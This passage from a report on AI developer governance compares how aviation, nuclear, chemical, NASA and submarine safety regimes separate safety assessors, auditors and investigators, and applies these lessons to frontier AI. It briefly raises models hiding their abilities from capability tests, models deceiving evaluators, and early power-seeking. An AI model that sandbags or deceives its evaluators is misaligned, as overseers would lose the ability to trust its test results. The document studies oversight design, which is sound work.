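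None of the four rules requires three departments. Two of them ban self-review, while ESARR 3 and OSHA's rule do not. Those bans apply to audits and to checks on work that someone else has finished. None covers the original safety assessment or an internal investigation.

Under OSHA's rule, the engineer who did every job in the harness case could do the audit alone, but she would need colleagues for the hazard analysis and the investigation. The airline rules would bar her from doing the audit. Appendix B would also bar her from verifying her own design or inspecting her own work. No rule in the table would bar her from taking part in the investigation.

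There may be good reasons for this gap. Investigators need to know the system, and the people who know it best are often those who were working on it when it failed. OSHA requires a contractor's employee on the team if the contractor's work was involved. In aviation, the worst events also go to an outside body, so a biased internal inquiry does less damage. The gap may also be an oversight, and the rules give no reason for it.

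Three of the four rules give whoever checks safety a direct route to senior management, but none mentions the board. In the IIA's Three Lines Model, an auditor who answers only to management does not count as the third line, which is internal audit. An airline's compliance monitoring manager, who has access to an executive, is closer to the second line, even though much of her work is auditing. A developer that copied the airline model would therefore have no internal audit in the IIA's sense.

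### Where the analogy to AI developers is weak

Airlines and nuclear plants need a licence or certificate to operate, and the authorities can make internal safety arrangements a condition of getting one. NRC's *Regulations, Standard Review Plan, SECY Paper, and NUREG-1055 Regarding Quality Assurance* sets out how applicants for a nuclear licence have to explain how they will satisfy Appendix B, and later control any changes to their quality assurance programmes. A head of quality at a nuclear plant can therefore tell an impatient executive that the licence depends on her work. Her counterpart at an American AI developer can't make that argument, because the company needs no such licence to train a frontier model.

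OSHA's rule does not require a licence either, so chemical plants are the closest match to AI developers in this respect. But it also requires the least independence of the three industries' rules. A developer could cite it as evidence that a regulator has allowed people in a serious industry to audit their own work, but not as evidence of how well those audits worked.

The rules also assume technology that engineers understand well and change slowly. Under Appendix B, companies check materials and systems against preset requirements, and test results against limits in the design documents. Under OSHA's rule, a plant records the safe upper and lower limits for temperature, pressure and flow before anyone analyses the hazards. A frontier model has no comparable set of limits. Its developer tests it after training to find out what it can do, and people still disagree about which results should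 count as safe. An auditor can confirm that a team followed its procedure, but she has fewer accepted standards for judging whether the procedure was good.

OSHA describes a similar problem in its non-binding guidance for the chemical industry. Checklists work well when a process is very stable, but less well after extensive change, because they may miss the most recent changes. The rule's fixed deadlines would also suit AI badly. At the pace of releases that Gomez and colleagues cite, about ten major models would appear between audits three years apart. Besides these scheduled audits, OSHA requires employers to consider the effect on safety before any change to chemicals, technology, equipment or procedures, other than a like-for-like replacement. An AI developer could adopt this requirement almost unchanged.

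The largest difference is the outside regulator. In aviation, government inspectors regularly scrutinize internal independence. North Macedonia's Civil Aviation Agency's *Compliance Monitoring System audit checklist* (2026), for example, has inspectors review how an airline keeps its audit function independent, look for evidence of a direct reporting line to the accountable manager, and check that compliance monitoring has enough staff. Under EASA's *Management System Assessment Tool* (2017), the authority should agree to audit an airline less often only if it has found the airline's compliance monitoring, hazard identification, risk assessment and management of change effective.

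Outside oversight also limits an airline's freedom to investigate itself. ICAO recommends that each state specify when a company with a safety management system may resolve certain safety events internally, and the outcome must still satisfy the authority. ICAO also states that these arrangements do not transfer the company's responsibilities to the state.

The written rules for these industries probably understate how independent their safety work is, because some of that independence comes from people outside the company. An AI developer that adopted only the internal rules would have auditors who did not audit their own work, but no inspector to ask how they stayed independent and no state body to take over the worst investigations. It would have to compensate by separating these roles more strictly inside the company or by using outsiders, whom it would choose and pay itself.

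## Separating safety judgement from schedule: NASA and the US submarine force

The rules for airlines, nuclear plants and chemical plants mostly leave safety decisions with the managers who run the operation, and have other people check their work. The US Navy's submarine force went further by giving control of the safety requirements to engineers who have no deadline to meet, and NASA did the same after losing two space shuttles. A manager responsible for cost and schedule cannot relax a requirement without these engineers' consent. A similar rule at an AI developer would prevent the head of a product launch from waiving a release condition alone.

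### What the Columbia board found

On 16 January 2003, about 82 seconds after the shuttle Columbia lifted off, a piece of insulating foam broke away from its fuel tank and hit the left wing. Sixteen days later the shuttle broke up as it re-entered the atmosphere, killing all seven astronauts. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) concludes that NASA's culture and structure had as much to do with the accident as the foam.

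The Shuttle programme controlled its own schedule, budget, safety and technical requirements. It also granted its own waivers, which allowed it to fly without meeting a requirement. NASA listed 4,222 items whose failure would destroy the shuttle and kill the crew, and 3,233 of them had waivers. More than a third of these waivers had not been reviewed in ten years.

NASA's field centres employed safety staff, but the programme paid for most of their work and could "buy" as much or as little as its budget allowed. The board objected that programmes were sustaining "the very livelihoods of the safety experts hired to oversee them". At the Johnson Space Center in Houston, one division chief held four roles across the centre, the programme and NASA headquarters. Before each launch he ran a safety review for headquarters, which meant reviewing his own activities, because he also advised the programme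 on safety.

Dependence on the programme also limited what safety staff could find out. They could not do their own detailed analyses, so they had to accept the programme's engineering or argue against it in meetings where the other side almost always had more information. While Columbia was in orbit, the safety staff on the teams handling the foam strike were largely silent. Other engineers asked for images of the shuttle to check for damage, but managers refused, so the engineers had to prove that the shuttle was in danger without the images that could have shown it.

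NASA had heard about these weaknesses before. After the shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, a presidential commission recommended a safety office that would be independent of the programmes and have direct authority across the agency. NASA created the office at headquarters but did not give its head that authority, and the staff at the centres, who did most of the safety work, still depended on the programmes they oversaw for money. This arrangement lasted 17 years, although Congress's auditors criticised the funding in 1990 and another review in 1999 found that the safety organisation was not independent enough.

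### NASA's technical authority

The board recommended an independent technical engineering authority for the Shuttle. It would set the technical standards, be the only body able to waive them, decide what counted as an anomaly, and verify for itself that a shuttle was ready to launch. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or programme cost. The board also wanted the headquarters safety office to have its own resources and direct authority over the Shuttle programme's whole safety organisation.

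Board member Stephen Turcotte said that "the programme should not be deciding its own margins", Warwick reported for FlightGlobal. Another member explained at a press conference that "independent" meant separate from the programme and its schedule, but not from NASA, according to a transcript on SpaceRef. The board left the detailed design to NASA. An internal NASA review applied the criticism to the whole agency, finding in its chapter *Organizational Structure* that NASA's safety and engineering organisations "lack authority and independence".

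SpaceNews reported that NASA chose Walter Cantrell, a retired rear admiral, to help set up and lead the technical authority. Cantrell had briefed the board on the Navy's submarine safety programme, and NASA's first design for the authority resembled that programme. The administrator delegated technical authority to the chief engineer, who passed it on to individual experts called warrant holders. Some covered a system, such as the orbiter, and others covered an engineering discipline. They set requirements and approved any exceptions. NASA paid for their work from a headquarters pool, and none of them reported to a programme manager. They had the same authority as the programme manager on questions of human safety, and disputes went up to headquarters.

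NASA issued the policy for this system in July 2005 and was replacing it by early 2006. Under a new administrator, Michael Griffin, it abolished the warrants and moved technical authority from a network of selected individuals to the existing organisations whose engineers did the technical work. These organisations answered to the directors of the field centres, and programme managers still had no control over technical authority. NASA wanted to make it clear who was responsible, and to rebuild technical expertise that it thought had become too thin. There had also been confusion about who owned which requirements. Griffin complained that some engineering managers believed they controlled all of them, including a programme's performance goals.

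Griffin kept the principle of separation. In his scheme, the technical authority certifies that the requirements are good enough for safe flight, the programme manager certifies that the programme has met them, and the safety organisation certifies that the manager has complied. Griffin argued in *The Role of Governance* (2013), an essay he wrote several years earlier while in office, that without separate chains of command either schedule or technical perfection would dominate and harm the project or the institution. *Technical Authority Process*, a later set of NASA slides, describes three technical authorities, for engineering, safety and mission assurance, and health and medicine. Programmes do not fund these authorities, according to an undated NASA briefing on the National Academies website.

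The first shuttle flight after the Columbia accident showed little sign that NASA's decision-making had changed. NASA cleared Discovery to fly in 2005 although its redesigned tank failed to meet the stricter standards set after the accident, according to Space.com's *NASA Propelled by Schedule Pressure, Report Says*. Managers overruled engineers who wanted further changes to the tank, and changed the ground rules of crucial analyses. Seven members of the group appointed to check NASA's reforms warned that checking them one at a time might give too favourable an impression (Crippen, Daniel and colleagues, 2005, *NASA Return to Flight Task Group Final Report*). The warrant system was still new, however, so this flight is a weak test of what a technical authority can do.

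The next flight, STS-121, tested the revised system. The programme decided to launch, and the engineering and safety side appealed because it was worried about foam coming off another part of the tank. The appeal reached Griffin, who let the launch go ahead. He thought the process had worked well, and it was certainly better than during Columbia's flight, when engineers' worried emails never reached the team managing the mission. NASA had separated safety from schedule at every level below Griffin, but he settled the hardest disputes and was also responsible for the schedule. His essay lists retiring the shuttle by 2010 and meeting NASA's commitments to the Space Station among the agency's goals.

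### SUBSAFE

The Navy developed its system after the submarine USS Thresher sank during a deep test dive on 10 April 1963, killing all 129 people on board. Sullivan (2003), in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, told Congress that the Navy believed one or more brazed pipe joints had failed and seawater had flooded the engine room. In the Navy's account, the spray short-circuited electrical equipment, which shut down the reactor. Ice then probably blocked the pipes used to blow water out of the ballast tanks, so the submarine could not surface.

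During Thresher's last period in the shipyard, inspectors had tested 145 of its roughly 3,000 brazed joints with a new ultrasonic method, on the condition that the tests did not delay the vessel. They found that 14 per cent were substandard, which implied more than 400 bad joints on the submarine. The Navy does not know the exact cause of the sinking, but it had allowed the schedule to limit a safety check that was already finding faults.

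Within two months the Navy had created its submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE. It aims only to keep water out of the submarine and make sure the submarine can recover if flooding starts. Other programmes cover fire, weapons and the reactor.

Three organisations at the Navy's ship engineering headquarters share power over certification. The programme manager is responsible for building or maintaining the submarine, for cost and schedule, and for meeting the safety requirements. The technical authority sets those requirements and decides whether any exception is acceptable. A submarine safety and quality assurance office manages SUBSAFE and audits the organisations that do the work. When a submarine is ready for sea trials, the programme manager presents the evidence with the other two present and in agreement. Any of the three can stop certification until the Navy resolves the problem.

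| | Shuttle before 2003 | NASA after the revision | SUBSAFE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets safety requirements | The programme | Technical authorities | Technical authority |
| Grants exceptions | The programme | Technical authorities | Technical authority |
| Pays the reviewers | Mostly the programme | NASA, outside programme budgets | The Navy, outside the programme manager's control |
| Settles a dispute | The programme | The administrator, if lower levels cannot agree | Nobody can certify until it is resolved |

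The Navy still gives the programme side a role in the final decision. The executive in charge of submarine programmes certifies new submarines, and the head of the undersea warfare directorate certifies those coming out of a major refit. That directorate also contains the safety office and the technical authority's representative. On an organisation chart, this looks less independent than what the Columbia board wanted for NASA. The reviewers are protected because neither official can certify a submarine without their agreement, and because approval includes discussing and resolving any dissent.

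SUBSAFE also limits the role of individual judgement. Certification depends on "objective quality evidence", such as signed records of each weld, test and installation. If the records are missing, the Navy will not certify the work "no matter who did the work or how well it was done", as Sullivan put it. The Columbia board found that many NASA hazard reports relied on subjective phrases such as "based on experience from previous flights". Under SUBSAFE's rules, a manager under schedule pressure could not use such a phrase in place of a test record.

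The Navy carries out two kinds of audit. In a certification audit, it examines one submarine's records and a sample of its installed equipment to establish whether the submarine is fit for sea trials and unrestricted operations. In functional audits, it periodically examines the policies and procedures of shipyards, contractors, the fleet and its own headquarters, and observes their work in progress. These organisations must also audit themselves.

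Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat, or one every three years. Between 1963 and Sullivan's testimony in October 2003, it lost one, USS Scorpion, in 1968. SUBSAFE had not certified Scorpion, and Sullivan said the evidence pointed to a cause that the programme would not have prevented. At the earlier rate, the Navy would have lost about 13 submarines in those 40 years, so the improvement is unlikely to be due to luck.

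But other things changed besides SUBSAFE. The earlier period included decades of submarines that predated nuclear power and modern hull designs. Sullivan, who was responsible for SUBSAFE's technical requirements, did not say how many submarines were at sea in each period or how often they dived, so his figures do not give a rate per submarine or per dive.

The timing also makes it difficult to credit the improvement to the division of power among the three organisations. The Navy set up the independent safety and quality assurance office only in September 1985, after 22 years without losing a certified submarine. The strict requirements and the audits both date from 1963, so they are a more likely cause.

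The Navy set up the office during a review of the whole programme. In the mid-1980s its auditors and a group of senior experts found complacency, which they blamed on past success. Staff had begun to treat standards as goals rather than requirements. NAVSEA, the Navy command that runs SUBSAFE, reported a later lecture in which Sullivan warned that complacency leads to the next tragedy.

### The argument for separation

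The argument has three premises: schedule pressure distorts safety judgements, an authority with no schedule to meet can resist that pressure, and it can do so only if it has its own budget and engineers.

There is good evidence that NASA was under schedule pressure before the Columbia accident. It had promised to launch an important part of the Space Station on 19 February 2004, and headquarters gave employees a screensaver that counted down to the date. In October 2002 foam from a shuttle's tank hit one of its booster rockets. Managers had always classed the loss of foam from that part of the tank as an "in-flight anomaly". This time they chose a less serious category, with a deadline for action that fell after the next launch. By December the schedule had no slack left, and NASA was skipping or deferring some tests it had previously called requirements.

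*NASA Responds to the Columbia Accident Report* (Cowing, 2003) reports that the board's chairman, Admiral Gehman, said every manager denied there was schedule pressure and every worker reported a lot of it. If the managers were sincere, asking them to resist the pressure would have achieved little, because they did not know it was there. This supports giving the decision to someone else.

It is harder to show that schedule pressure changed the decision about the foam. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board inferred that the schedule was "surely in the back of managers' minds". Foam had been hitting shuttles for 22 years without destroying one, and managers had come to see it as a maintenance problem. They might have made the same decision with no deadline. The Navy's reviewers also blamed past success for the complacency they found in the 1980s. Separation removes one source of bias, but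 an independent engineer can grow just as used to a recurring fault as a programme manager can.

The board cited the Aerospace Corporation as evidence that an independent authority makes better decisions. The corporation is a research centre that verifies rockets for the US Air Force and has no schedule or cost pressure of its own. Air Force launches had a failure probability of 2.9 per cent, compared with 14.6 per cent for commercial ones. The two groups may also have differed in their rockets, budgets and testing, so the figures do not show how much of the gap came from independent verification.

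Critics of separation can argue that people kept away from the schedule may also end up too far from the work. The board found that NASA's system safety engineers were cut off from mainstream engineering and had too little influence on design. Griffin's revision was partly a response to this problem and gave authority to the engineering organisations that worked on the projects. NASA also expected the technical authority to consult the senior engineers in the relevant discipline before directing a programme, according to its *Technical Authority FAQs*. The drawback is that engineers may have to judge whether a design they helped produce can have a waiver, and keeping programme managers out of their chain of command does not solve this problem.

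A programme manager may also stop worrying about safety once it becomes someone else's job, and push for every exception until somebody refuses. Both organisations try to prevent this by keeping the manager accountable. A submarine's programme manager must attest that the vessel is safe for sea trials, and workers sign for each job they do. At annual training, Navy staff listen to a two-minute recording of a submarine's hull collapsing. These measures make it hard to claim that safety was somebody else's responsibility, but neither Griffin nor Sullivan offers evidence on how programme managers behave when someone else can refuse them. The Columbia board also warned more generally that extra layers of protection make an organisation more complex, and that complexity can itself cause failures.

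The premise about budgets and engineers has the strongest support because NASA tried the alternative. Its safety organisation had a formal role in launch decisions but, when it mattered, had no analysis of its own with which to challenge the programme's.

Engineers who only review other people's work may gradually lose the skills they need to review it well. Naval Reactors, which is responsible for the Navy's nuclear propulsion, regularly moves key headquarters staff into field posts to keep their knowledge current. It also assigns safety to its technical engineers rather than to a separate safety office, so the people who can refuse a waiver are practising engineers.

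A technical authority can struggle to keep enough engineers. After years of staff cuts, Sullivan's command began a recruitment drive in 1998 and hired more than 1,000 engineers, but so many others left that it gained only 300. He told Congress he still worried about whether the Navy could adequately support and oversee submarine construction and maintenance. If a technical authority loses too many engineers, it may keep its formal powers but have to rely on the programme's analysis, as NASA's safety staff did in 2003.

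## Whether auditors should be separate from safety assessors

NASA and the US submarine force took control of safety requirements away from managers with deadlines. The engineers who control those requirements can still make mistakes, so somebody has to check their work. A company could have the same engineers do this, because they know the work best. ISO 26262, the car industry's standard, allows a company to combine the safety assessment with the audit, but the submarine force has a separate office do its audits.

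### The reasoning behind a separate auditor

People who want separate auditors reason roughly as follows:

1. Assessors who audit their own assessments are in a position of self-review.
2. Whatever made them miss a flaw the first time will probably make them miss it again.
3. The board then receives two reports but hears only one opinion.
4. A separate auditor would catch some of the flaws that the assessors missed.

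If the same people assess a model and audit the assessment, they are reviewing their own work. The case is less clear when two members of one team audit each other's assessments. This might satisfy the airline rules, since neither reviews her own work. But they share a manager, a budget and a way of testing models, and each knows that the other will soon audit her.

People who recheck their own work can still catch slips, but they are much less likely to notice a mistaken belief, such as the engineer's trust in her broken test harness.

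### How often two reviewers miss the same flaw

The value of an audit depends on how often the auditor misses the same flaws as the assessor. Suppose that the assessor misses a serious flaw with probability p and the auditor with probability q. A reviewer who sees the flaw but keeps quiet also counts as missing it. If their misses have nothing to do with each other, both miss the flaw with probability pq. If their misses tend to coincide, the probability is higher by an amount that depends on the correlation between them, r:

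P(both miss) = pq + r√(p(1−p)q(1−q))

This follows from the definition of correlation for two yes-or-no events, which subtracts pq from the probability that both occur and divides the result by the square root in the formula.

The table assumes that each reviewer misses 20 per cent of flaws. The last column also assumes that one model in ten has a serious flaw before review, and that neither reviewer rejects a sound model.

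| Correlation | Both miss the flaw | Auditor misses a flaw that the assessor missed | An approved model has a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| No auditor | – | – | 2.2% |
| r = 0 | 4% | 20% | 0.4% |
| r = 0.5 | 12% | 60% | 1.3% |
| r = 1 | 20% | 100% | 2.2% |

If the correlation between the auditors' misses and the safety assessors' misses is 1, the audit catches none of the flaws the assessors missed, and the board learns nothing from it. If the correlation is 0.5, the audit catches half as many of those flaws as it would if the misses were unrelated.

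Two reviewers can miss the same flaws even if they never speak. Suppose a launch date is close during a quarter of all reviews, and each reviewer then rushes and misses 65 per cent of flaws, compared with 5 per cent the rest of the time. Each reviewer misses 20 per cent overall, but about 11 per cent of flaws are missed by both, nearly three times as many as if their misses were unrelated. The launch date accounts for all of the correlation between their misses, which is about 0.42.

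Separation therefore helps only as far as it lowers the correlation. Giving the auditor a different manager should help if the pressure comes from a shared one, but it will not help if both reviewers rely on the same faulty harness. A company has to work out what its reviewers share before it can tell which kind of separation is worthwhile.

The auditor's competence also matters. If the safety assessor misses 20 per cent of flaws, an auditor who misses 60 per cent, with no correlation between their misses, leaves 12 per cent that both miss. An auditor who misses only 20 per cent, but whose misses have a correlation of 0.5 with the assessor's, also leaves 12 per cent. An outsider who knows little about AI models may therefore be no better than a capable insider.

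The correlation can even be negative if the auditor concentrates on the areas where assessors are weak. If each reviewer misses 20 per cent of flaws, together they would miss none at a correlation of −0.25. No company should expect to achieve that. But repeating the assessor's tests will mostly find the same flaws, so auditors should spend their time checking the things she took for granted, such as the harness, where they are more likely to find something new.

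### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested whether real auditors become more reliable when a company has less influence over them, which the formula cannot show. Their 2013 paper, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, studied the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories with high pollution potential had needed a yearly environmental audit since 1996. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year and measured pollutants in its air and water emissions. The safeguards looked strict on paper. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could audit a factory for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for inaccurate reports.

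The researchers worked with the state regulator on a sample of 473 factories. For about half of them, chosen at random, they changed the system for the 2009 and 2010 audits:

- The researchers assigned the auditors at random.
- A central pool paid each auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, or about $900. Factories under the old system reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, which was probably too little to cover the measurements.
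- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the colleges' readings.

Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also took readings at a sample of factories under the old system. They found 56 per cent of readings within the legal limits, while the auditors had reported a share 29 percentage points higher. The gap was especially wide for particles in chimney smoke, where auditors reported 7 per cent of readings over the limit and the colleges found 59 per cent. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, and the researchers concluded that auditors were making numbers up.

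Under the new system, auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report a pollutant falsely as within the limit. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported fewer readings within the limits at factories in the new system. This makes it unlikely that the new system simply attracted more honest firms, although the estimate for these firms is less certain when it includes the colleges' readings. Average pollution from factories in the new system also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mainly because the dirtiest ones cut their emissions.

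Working for separate companies did not make the old auditors truthful. The reform changed who chose and paid them, and whether anyone checked their readings. A developer can copy much of this internally. The head of audit, rather than the head of evaluation, can decide who audits the evaluation team. The board can set the audit budget. Another team can rerun a random sample of the auditors' tests without warning, and the company can base auditors' bonuses on accuracy instead of release dates.

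Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy payments began, which suggests that the payments had a separate effect, but the researchers did not randomise them separately. They also caution that the results may not apply in other sectors.

There are good reasons to be cautious about applying the Gujarat results to AI developers. An auditor in Gujarat could lose one factory's business and still have other clients, whereas an internal auditor has only one employer. The colleges could check a reading against the actual pollution. A second team at an AI developer can check whether a test score is reproducible, but it has no comparable way to measure whether the release was safe. The new system in Gujarat mostly discouraged dishonesty, so it provides little evidence about honest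 auditors who share the assessors' mistaken assumptions.

A 2011 study by the finance researchers Griffin and Tang, cited by Duflo and colleagues, compared two teams at the same credit rating agency. An internal surveillance team judged complex bundles of debt more accurately than the ratings team, which was closer to the business. This fits the idea that distance from the business improves judgement, although the teams may have differed in skill or information as well as in incentives.

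### What a board learns from internal audit

Directors from outside management work part-time and rely on executives for information, and the executives may tell them what they want to hear. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, proposes internal audit as a remedy. A chief risk officer would tell the board how large the risks are, and the chief auditor would tell it how far to trust that report rather than estimate the risks again.

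Schuett uses OpenAI to illustrate what a board may not know. OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023, and directors reportedly felt that he had withheld important information. Schuett admits that it is hard to tell what internal audit would have changed, so the case shows that the problem can be serious but not that internal audit would solve it.

Schuett makes a stronger argument about capability tests, which can mislead. The developer may never have tested for the ability that matters, or the results may not carry over from the laboratory to real use. The people who test a model during training often also build it, and they may play down a worrying result without realising it. Most tests also record only what a model does, so they would become unreliable if models learned to hide their abilities. Auditors could question how the developer chose its tests, attend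 the meetings where staff discuss the results, and challenge convenient interpretations. He adds that auditors with enough technical skill could test models for deception themselves.

This last suggestion makes it harder to separate audit from assessment. If an assessor relies on an auditor's deception test to approve a release, the auditor has contributed to the assessment and should not audit it later. A developer can avoid the problem by having auditors run tests only to check the assessors' results.

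Internal audit could also check whether the developer follows its safety framework. When Schuett wrote, the frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind included commitments to pause if their safeguards were inadequate for a model's abilities. A pause would be extremely costly, so the people involved have a strong incentive to find the safeguards adequate. An auditor with no stake in the release would be better able to judge whether they followed the framework properly or only completed its steps as a formality.

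Schuett would also let employees take concerns to internal audit. Suppose an engineer believes a model shows early signs of seeking power, and the research lead threatens to fire her if she says so. Auditors who don't report to management could take her concern to the board without sending sensitive details outside the company. Schuett acknowledges that this is not a typical job for internal audit.

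He acknowledges that senior managers often find informal ways to influence internal audit, so he wants outside auditors, independent red teams and ethics boards as well. He also cites studies that associate internal audit with stronger controls and better fraud prevention in other industries. These studies are encouraging, but well-run companies may have both good controls and good auditors without one causing the other.

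One of Schuett's recommendations could work against separation. He wants the different reviewers to use the same terms, risk categories, threat models and thresholds, because a board that gets many unconnected reports may tire of them, and the reports may still leave gaps. Shared terms would make the reports easier to compare. But a threat model is an account of who or what might cause harm and how, and reviewers who start from the same one may all overlook whatever it omits. It would be safer for them to develop their threat models separately and compare them afterwards.

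### What auditors examine, who employs them and what they see

A developer that sets up internal audit has to decide what to audit. Gomez and colleagues compare audits of the model, the systems around it and the company's governance. Model audits provide the most direct evidence of danger, but they need scarce specialists and can delay a release. They also give auditors the most opportunity to reuse the safety assessors' tests and repeat any mistakes in them.

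Audits of the surrounding systems can use established methods from IT and cybersecurity. They can show whether the company would notice a jailbreak (a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards), but not how often jailbreaks succeed. Governance audits are the cheapest, but they can fail to reflect what happens in practice. Before its 2017 data breach, for example, the credit-reporting company Equifax had risk registers and incident policies but had not patched known vulnerabilities.

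The auditors can be employees, outsiders or a mixture. Employees know the company and can work within its existing security, but the public may see them as judging their own company's work. An outside firm is quick to bring in and looks more independent, though it may also want to sell the developer consulting services. Companies can change their approach over time, as the British bank Monzo did when it moved from a fully outsourced audit function in 2018 to a largely in-house one by 2024.

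Gomez and colleagues favour a chief auditor inside the company who can call in outside specialists. They cite METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by the company's models. METR, a research organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities, relied mainly on Anthropic's responses to detailed assumptions and did not directly inspect the most sensitive evidence. This approach protects secrets and can expose weak reasoning, but a reviewer who works from a company's answers may repeat any factual errors in them.

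How much auditors can conclude depends on what they are allowed to see:

| Type of information | Examples | What auditors cannot do without it | Security risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | Organisation charts, policies, board minutes | Plan audits well or establish who is responsible | Low |
| Procedural | Written procedures, system documents, test methods | Judge whether controls are well designed | Moderate |
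| Operational | Interviews, walkthroughs, incident records | Find out whether controls work in practice | Medium to high |
| Technical | Model weights, logs, test results | Check directly how models and technical controls behave | Highest |

An auditor could have learned from the written procedures that nobody was required to check the harness after an update, but she would have needed technical information to discover that it was cutting results short.

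Gomez and colleagues base their comparison on professional standards and examples from other industries, and they did not test any of these arrangements at an AI developer. Their work is more useful for identifying trade-offs than for predicting how well a particular design would perform.

### Scarce experts and paper audits

Few people know both frontier AI and internal auditing, so a developer that turns its best assessors into auditors may weaken its assessments. In the earlier example, each reviewer missed 20 per cent of flaws, the correlation was 0.5, and 12 per cent of flaws got past both. Suppose that separation halves the correlation to 0.25, but the loss of staff raises the assessor's miss rate to 30 per cent. About 11 per cent of flaws then get past both, only slightly fewer than before. If the assessor's miss rate rises to 40 per cent, about 13 per cent get past both, which is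 worse than without separation.

Schuett suggests training some professional auditors in AI and some AI governance experts in auditing. A company can also recruit auditors from its own technical teams, as long as they observe a cooling-off period before auditing controls they helped design. Brundage and colleagues suggest that several outside organisations could work together if one lacks the necessary skills.

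The shortage of AI specialists is a strong objection to a large, separate team for model audits. It is a much weaker objection to separating audits of governance and surrounding systems, which need fewer specialists. A developer with few specialists could separate those audits first and bring in outsiders for occasional model audits.

Auditors who don't understand the technology may fall back on checking paperwork. Brundage and colleagues worry that audits of frontier developers could become a "checkbox exercise", and they want auditors to choose their own measures as well as check the company's. Access to day-to-day operations also helps. Gomez and colleagues point to audits of Boeing's 737 MAX, in which operational evidence revealed systematic failures to follow written procedures. The Gujarat experiment suggests also repeating a random sample of the work. Auditors who rerun a few tests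 with different software would rely less on the developer's paperwork.

### When an extra checker makes people less careful

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts called for more guards at American nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, Sagan (2004) warned that this could make the sites less secure in three ways. Extra guards may share a weakness that defeats them all (common-mode error). Each guard may make less effort because others are on duty (social shirking). People may also take more risks because they feel better protected (overcompensation).

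Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, agreed that it is wrong to treat guards like spare components that don't affect each other's performance. He noted that the same issue arises in almost any decision about how many staff to assign to a safety-critical task. At an AI developer, an assessor may stop checking a doubtful result because an auditor will look at it later, while the auditor assumes that a competent assessor has already checked it. An executive may also approve a riskier release because the company has auditors.

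If two reviewers relax until each misses 30 per cent of flaws, and the correlation between their misses is 0.5, then 19.5 per cent of flaws get past both. The company would be paying two reviewers for about the same protection as one careful assessor who misses 20 per cent.

AI safety staff might relax if auditors also check for problems, but there is limited evidence that this happens. Sagan's argument is theoretical. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) simulated a simple security system as guards were added, and the results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses. A simulation can show that the reasoning is coherent, but not how much AI safety staff would relax.

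A company can also organise audits to discourage shirking. If auditors examine only a random sample of assessments, the assessor cannot count on them to catch a particular mistake. The company can record what the assessor and the auditor each missed, so that neither can use the other's review to excuse its own mistakes. It should also avoid treating an audit report as permission to release a model, because that would encourage executives to rely on an audit that may not have covered that model.

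### Delay and leaks

Schuett accepts that internal audit can slow a company down. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released its GPT-4 model in 2023. He thinks auditors would plausibly have found flaws in some of its risk assessment methods, which could have taken further weeks or months to fix. In his view, such a delay could also benefit the company. He points out that Alphabet lost $100 billion in market value after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. The Bard example is weak support for internal audit, since auditors who check safety processes might easily have missed factual errors in a demonstration.

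Most audits don't need to be completed before a model is released. The assessor judges each model before its release, while auditors examine the process that all releases share. At the pace of releases that Gomez and colleagues cite, a yearly audit would cover a process used for about three major models. Even the rapid reviews they describe take six to eight weeks, or about half the time between releases, so routinely requiring one before release would be impractical. Rapid reviews make more sense after a safety incident or when a model turns out to have an unexpected ability.

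When audits are infrequent, their findings go out of date. In August 2025, Anthropic reported cyberattacks in which people used its model but still closely directed the operations. In November it reported a campaign in which AI carried out most of the operation. An audit plan based on the first report could have been targeting the wrong risks within three months. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to state the assumptions behind it and to lapse when those assumptions no longer hold. Automated checks of logs and access controls can also run between audits, though somebody then has to check the automated system.

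Auditors' access also creates a security risk. Each additional person who can see model weights or details of the safeguards could leak them or have their account hacked. The risk is usually smaller with internal auditors, who work within the company's existing security. Many governance audits don't require access to technical secrets.

A developer can limit access to its most sensitive material rather than refuse it. OpenAI gave Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, access to the internal reasoning of two of its models, with limits on time and rate. A developer can also use secure rooms or monitored sessions. If it still has to withhold technical evidence, Gomez and colleagues want its auditors to offer only limited assurance and explain how the missing evidence affects their conclusions. The board can then decide whether keeping the secret is worth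 the extra uncertainty.

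## Whether incident investigators should be separate from both

Even with separate assessors and auditors, a developer will sometimes overlook a serious flaw. If the flaw leads to an incident, an investigator has to explain what went wrong, including why neither the assessors nor the auditors prevented it. Assessors or auditors who took on this job might have to investigate their own work, although their knowledge of the model and the safety process would be useful.

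### Why assessors, auditors and responders should not lead

Investigators may have to conclude that the safety assessment was wrong. In the harness case, the assessor accepted a score of 12 per cent. If she led the investigation, she would decide whether to stop at the software fault or also examine why nobody had questioned the score. The argument for separating investigators from auditors is weaker, because an auditor who has never examined the evaluation process has no earlier conclusion to defend. The IIA recognises that some organisations place investigation inside internal audit. Still, an auditor who leads an investigation might have to report that her own department should have examined the evaluation process. If she recommends changes, somebody else will have to audit them.

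Witnesses may speak more freely to people who do not judge or discipline them. An engineer who admits to an assessor that she skipped a check can expect closer scrutiny of her next model. After the Columbia accident, workers told an outside board about schedule pressure that every manager denied. This shows that staff will tell outsiders things their managers dispute, but these workers might have told an internal investigator the same thing. How the company uses witnesses' statements probably matters more than which department the investigator belongs to. Engineers will soon stop telling an investigator much if the interview notes end up in a disciplinary file.

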